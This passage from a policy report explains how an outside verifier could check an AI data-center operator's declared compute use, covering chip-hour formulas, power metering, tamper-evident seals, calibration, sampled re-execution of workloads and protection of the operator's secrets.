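Chip-hours accounted for = declared model operations / (peak operations per hour × assumed MFU)

The verifier assumes that the operator ran the work efficiently, so it sets the MFU high. If it set the MFU low, an operator with better software than expected could finish the declared work early and use the spare hours for something else.

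This caution can make an honest operator look guilty. A training run of 10^25 FLOP on chips with a peak of 10^15 FLOP per second needs 6.94 million chip-hours at an MFU of 40%, almost the whole monthly capacity of the 10,000-accelerator site. A verifier who assumes 50% would expect the run to need only 5.56 million, so the other 1.39 million would appear unexplained. At 50% utilization, those hours would be enough for another 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP.

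| MFU the verifier assumes | Chip-hours credited | Apparently unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| 40% (the true figure) | 6.94 million | 0 |
| 45% | 6.17 million | 0.77 million (11%) |
| 50% | 5.56 million | 1.39 million (20%) |
| 60% | 4.63 million | 2.31 million (33%) |

The opposite mistake is just as large. If the verifier assumes 40% and the operator reaches 50%, the run takes 5.56 million chip-hours, and the verifier can mistake 1.39 million chip-hours of other work for part of it.

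Baker and colleagues would base the assumed MFU on what similar workloads have achieved on similar clusters, or on a detailed model of the hardware, instead of using a large overestimate. They also suggest that the verifier could help the operator reach the assumed MFU, perhaps with compensation. Between rival states, this help would transfer technology, but Baker and colleagues expect the effect to be limited because training runs commonly reach about 50% MFU already.

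These remedies suit large training runs better than customer serving. An operator may run its serving chips well below their best speed because customers want quick answers, and technical help would not change that. If serving ran at an MFU of 10% and the verifier assumed 50%, then 80% of the chip-hours would look unexplained. The verifier would need a separate MFU assumption for each kind of work, and evidence that response times were as short as the operator claimed.

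The formula also depends on the chip's peak speed. Baker and colleagues would have the verifier check the manufacturer's figure, since a manufacturer might side with an operator from its own country. The verifier could compare the chip with known chips or, for a more precise answer, take a sample apart and scan its circuits.

### Estimating operations from power

Another method requires no assumption about efficiency. The verifier measures the chips' power, converts it into operations, and compares the result with the declared model operations multiplied by an agreed ratio of hardware FLOPs utilization (HFU) to model FLOPs utilization (MFU). Chips that spend much of their time waiting for data use less energy, so the verifier does not automatically suspect their owner.

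The weak point is the conversion from energy to operations. To be safe, the verifier must assume that each joule performed as many operations as the declared work allows. Operations per joule varied twofold in measurements of 16-bit work on the A100, so an honest run of 10^25 operations at the least efficient end could look like a run of 2 × 10^25, a worse false alarm than any in the table above. Re-running a sample of the work would narrow the range, but only if the verifier knew the operator's clock speed.

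A verifier cannot apply the strictest versions of both this method and the chip-hour method to the same training run. If it assumes top efficiency, it cannot also assume that the chips repeated no computation, because a ratio of 1 would slow training down.

### Matching chip-hours to power patterns

A verifier can also check whether each active chip-hour is consistent with a workload the operator declared. It first finds the power pattern a confirmed workload should produce, either by running the workload on similar hardware or by calculating the pattern. It then credits only the chip-hours whose power draw follows that pattern. The pattern could also include other measurements, such as the rate at which data enters and leaves the chip.

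This method needs no estimate of MFU or of energy per operation, but declared work must have a pattern that stays stable over time and differs from that of undeclared work. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* tested both points on one chip. The monitor flagged only 5 of 850 windows in five recordings of token generation made on four days, although three of those recordings were part of the reference. Declared work scored from 0.39 to 0.68 on the monitor's scale and undeclared work from 0.66 to 0.71, so there was little separation between them.

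The method fails if the operator declares kinds of work that the verifier has not recorded, or if other work can produce a pattern the verifier accepts. Baker and colleagues list the second problem as open. Someone would also have to update the library of patterns with every new model and software release.

A verifier would probably combine the three methods. For example, if better software raised the operator's MFU above the assumed figure, the power pattern might change too, so pattern matching could expose an error in the chip-hour count. Work unrelated to AI complicates all three methods. Baker and colleagues suggest that operators could move it to ordinary processors or agree on a separate way to check it.

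### Where to put the meters

The closer a meter is to the chip, the less the verifier has to subtract, but the more meters it needs. No one in this literature gives a price per meter. As a guide, *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), expects that verification equipment must cost less than 10% of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. If each accelerator costs $30,000, 1% of the example site's accelerators is $3 million. The last column divides that sum among the meters:

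| Meter position | Meters for 10,000 accelerators | What else the reading includes | Budget per meter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site feed | A few | Cooling, electrical losses, storage, network, ordinary servers | Ample |
| Rack of 72 accelerators | 139 | Processors, memory, switches, any fans | About $22,000 |
| Server with 8 accelerators | 1,250 | Processors, memory, any fans | $2,400 |
| Individual chip | 10,000 | Very little | $300 |

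These budgets leave nothing for the computers that re-run declared work, so the real ones would be smaller.

Precise readings of individual chips may require extra parts, and adding them would mean changing the server's design. A clamp is simpler but can miss some of the current. The probe in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* went around the H200's power cable, so it did not record the current that the card draws through its slot. Putting a sensor on every AI chip in a country would also take millions of devices. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* predicts that agreements will rarely allow such close access.

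Server meters look like the best compromise because a meter on each server lets the verifier count busy hours directly. With only a site total, the verifier has to infer those hours from an assumed power draw for busy servers, and in the earlier example a 10% error in that assumption changed the estimate by 13%. The Brookhaven server drew 1.86 kW when idle and at least 4.68 kW in every training test, so the two states are easy to tell apart. Servers that are loaded but waiting, or that have only some of their chips busy, remain ambiguous.

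Baker and colleagues suggest taking readings either at random moments or so often that an operator could not practically slow its chips before each one.

### Seals, hidden supplies and calibration

The verifier owns the meters, but they sit in the operator's building, where someone could tamper with them. A tamper-evident enclosure shows whether someone has opened it, while a tamper-proof one prevents interference or disables the device if someone interferes. Baker and colleagues consider tamper-proofing much harder. They would use tamper-evident packaging and cameras, and send inspectors to check a random sample of the enclosures. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, also argues for tamper-evident equipment, modeled on nuclear inspections.

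The MIRI draft is stricter because the suspected party is a state with first-rate technical skills. In addition to using seals, the verifier would continuously monitor who enters the data center, which devices they touch and how the cables run, using guards if necessary. A regulator dealing with a single company could probably manage with seals, cameras and occasional visits.

A sealed meter does not record electricity that reaches the chips by another route. An unmetered supply of 1 MW could run about 1,000 busy accelerators, which would provide about 720,000 chip-hours in a 30-day month. Baker and colleagues propose that inspectors look for hidden cables and unmetered backup generators, and compare the metered power with the site's cooling equipment, electrical equipment and heat. During construction, inspectors could check that the building matches its plans and has no hidden rooms, as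 nuclear inspectors do.

A verifier can check meters at different levels against one another. The electricity used by servers, other IT equipment and cooling, plus electrical losses, should add up to the site meter's reading. If the total falls short, something downstream of the site meter is using power that the other figures don't include. Electricity that bypasses all the meters won't show up in this comparison, so inspections and heat measurements are still necessary.

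Before relying on any of these readings, the verifier has to calibrate them on known work. It could have the operator switch 100 servers like Brookhaven's from idle to an agreed training program. The server meter readings should rise by about 606 kW in total, and the site meter reading by somewhat more. The difference shows how much cooling and losses increase with load, which the verifier would otherwise have to guess from an average PUE. The verifier would need to repeat the test in different seasons and for each type of server, and make sure that the operator ran nothing else on those servers during each test.

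The verifier can also calibrate on its own chips, since A100s of the same model agreed to within 2–3%. But if the manufacturer sides with the operator, those chips might contain hidden functions that distort the test. Baker and colleagues suggest converting the program to run on a type of chip the verifier trusts, or comparing the results with a model of how the chip should behave. Simulating the chip in full takes roughly 10,000 times the resources of running it, so it would work only for very small tests.

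### Re-running samples of the declared work

Meters cannot confirm that the declared work took place, so the verifier reruns randomly chosen parts of it using records the operator keeps. For training, the verifier can start from a saved copy of the model, process the same data and compare the result with the next saved copy. For inference, it can run the same model on the same prompts and compare the answers.

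Re-running a workload may not reproduce the original results, because many programs choose words partly at random and rounding errors depend on the order in which a chip adds numbers. Baker and colleagues propose having the operator record its random seeds (the starting values for the random choices) and re-running whole batches of requests together. They conclude that repeating inference exactly is feasible. The MIRI draft cites Verde, a system that produced identical results on several Nvidia GPUs by fixing the order of operations and calculating in fp32. An A100's peak speed in fp32 is a sixteenth of its 16-bit peak, so operators would be reluctant to use that format for everyday work.

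A small sample goes a long way. If a share f of the declared segments is false and a re-run always exposes a false one, the chance that n random segments include at least one of them is

1 − (1 − f)^n

To have a 95% chance of finding at least one false segment, the verifier needs to sample 59 segments if 5% are false, and 299 if 1% are. If the operator divided the run's 6.94 million chip-hours into 10,000 equal segments, re-running 59 of them would take about 41,000 chip-hours, or 0.6% of the total. Fifty-seven chips could do this in a month. The MIRI draft argues that sampling deters an operator who wants to stay undetected, because a single failed check can expose it.

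Researchers have shown that an operator can sometimes construct results for a false segment that pass a simple re-run, so the verifier needs further tests of the data and the program. Baker and colleagues suggest that operators may have to submit two versions of a program, one that is easy to inspect and one that runs at full speed. The verifier would check that both give similar results. It must also check that the operator does not claim credit for the same work twice.

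A mismatch could come from a faulty chip or a bug in the verifier's software rather than from cheating, so the MIRI draft has the two sides investigate it under a procedure they agreed on beforehand. Under the same draft, an operator that cannot produce the records it committed to fails the check outright.

### Protecting the operator's secrets

A re-run can involve model weights, training data and customers' prompts, which are among an operator's most valuable and sensitive assets. Detailed measurements can also reveal secrets. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* cites research in which observers worked out a model's architecture from a GPU's magnetic emissions. Utility totals are much less sensitive. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) notes that states can share electricity data more readily than other intelligence.

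Baker and colleagues base their approach to the meters on the practice of the International Atomic Energy Agency. Its inspectors read their instruments' logs on site, under the facility owner's supervision, so the instruments do not need to transmit anything. The owner may open a random sample of the instruments to check that they do nothing beyond their agreed task. For AI, both sides could also agree on one simple, published design to use everywhere.

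Re-execution needs a computer that neither side can misuse, which the literature calls a trusted cluster. The verifier supplies, secures and runs the chips. The operator supervises their use and controls everything that leaves the room, including people, storage devices and radio signals. The only output might be a yes or no on whether the sample matched. A verifier needs more information than that to follow up on odd results, so the two sides would have to agree on how much may leave.

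Under the MIRI draft, each side runs the sample on its own machine in an isolated area inside the operator's building, so they don't need a computer that both trust. No result leaves until the two machines' outputs match. In the meantime, the verifier receives only hashes, which are short codes computed from the data. The hashes don't reveal the data, but they let the verifier detect any later change to it, because changing even one character would produce a different hash.

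### Logging on the chip and on the network

A verifier could learn more from the chips. H100s already have counters for operations, memory accesses and power, according to Ansari. In principle, logging on the chip leaves the smallest margin of error. But the current counters were made for debugging, and ordinary chip software can access them, so Ansari considers them the weakest option against an operator who wants to cheat. He cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop secure versions, and another four years for them to become widespread.

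Network monitoring is closer to metering, since the verifier can add it to existing data centers. Devices called taps record the data that enters and leaves a group of servers. The MIRI draft uses them to identify each piece of AI work so that the verifier can select it for a re-run. A power meter cannot identify individual pieces of work. Capturing all the traffic between individual chips, however, would require manufacturers to redesign the hardware that carries it.

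Taps work only if data cannot bypass them. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* concludes that component costs would not stop a verifier from limiting every other route in or out of a rack to about a kilobit per second. At that speed, copying a terabyte would take around 250 years.

Neither approach covers unmonitored computers. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), which develops the network taps, excludes undeclared computing resources from its scope. A site's electricity meter can reveal an unmonitored room full of servers in the same building, so power readings would still be useful alongside taps.

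### What exists in late 2026

The basic equipment, including electricity meters, cameras and seals, is already on the market, and cloud providers already keep billing records of chip-hours. Ansari rates power monitoring as ready for coarse detection, but not yet for identifying AI work. When he wrote in April 2026, no published study had measured how often power-based detection of training raises false alarms. Several have since done so, but none used measurements from a working data center.

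The most advanced hardware in use is a laboratory rig. Amodo Design, which hosts GPUs with sensors attached for security research, provided the H200 and current probe for *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*. Researchers have only simulated the search for training at a facility meter, and the figures for β are still based on a chip's own counter.

Trusted clusters and network taps for this purpose are still proposals. According to the MIRI draft, engineers should be able to assemble most of its system from existing components, but the draft is a request for criticism, and nobody has tested the system's security in practice. None of the studies discussed so far describes a pilot in which an outside party reconciled a real operator's declaration with its own meters. Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that most verification methods needed years of research. They added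 that inspectors could start immediately on simpler tasks, such as counting chips and installing cameras, and that more physical access can often make up for missing technology.

### The order of the checks

A verifier would sensibly start with the utility total, because it is easy to obtain and reveals little about the operator's work. The verifier can use it to refute some false claims, such as a declared pause that never happened, but uncertainty about the PUE makes it a poor measure of chip-hours.

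With its own site meters, the verifier can also measure electricity from on-site generators, which a utility bill leaves out, and can take readings often enough to look for the regular power fluctuations of training. A separate meter on the IT load removes the uncertainty about PUE.

Server meters show which machines were active and when. If the chip-hours calculated from this record exceed the declared amount by more than the meters' error, the operator has to account for specific servers on specific days, which is much harder than explaining a gap in a monthly total.

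Re-execution comes last because it takes the most resources and involves the operator's secrets. It confirms that the declared work ran and measures how efficiently the program uses the chips. In the example of the 10^25 FLOP run, a re-run that also reached an MFU of 40% would account for the 1.39 million chip-hours that had seemed unexplained. But always accepting the measured figure would give operators a reason to declare slow programs, so the verifier would still have to ask why this program fell short of the 50% that others reach.
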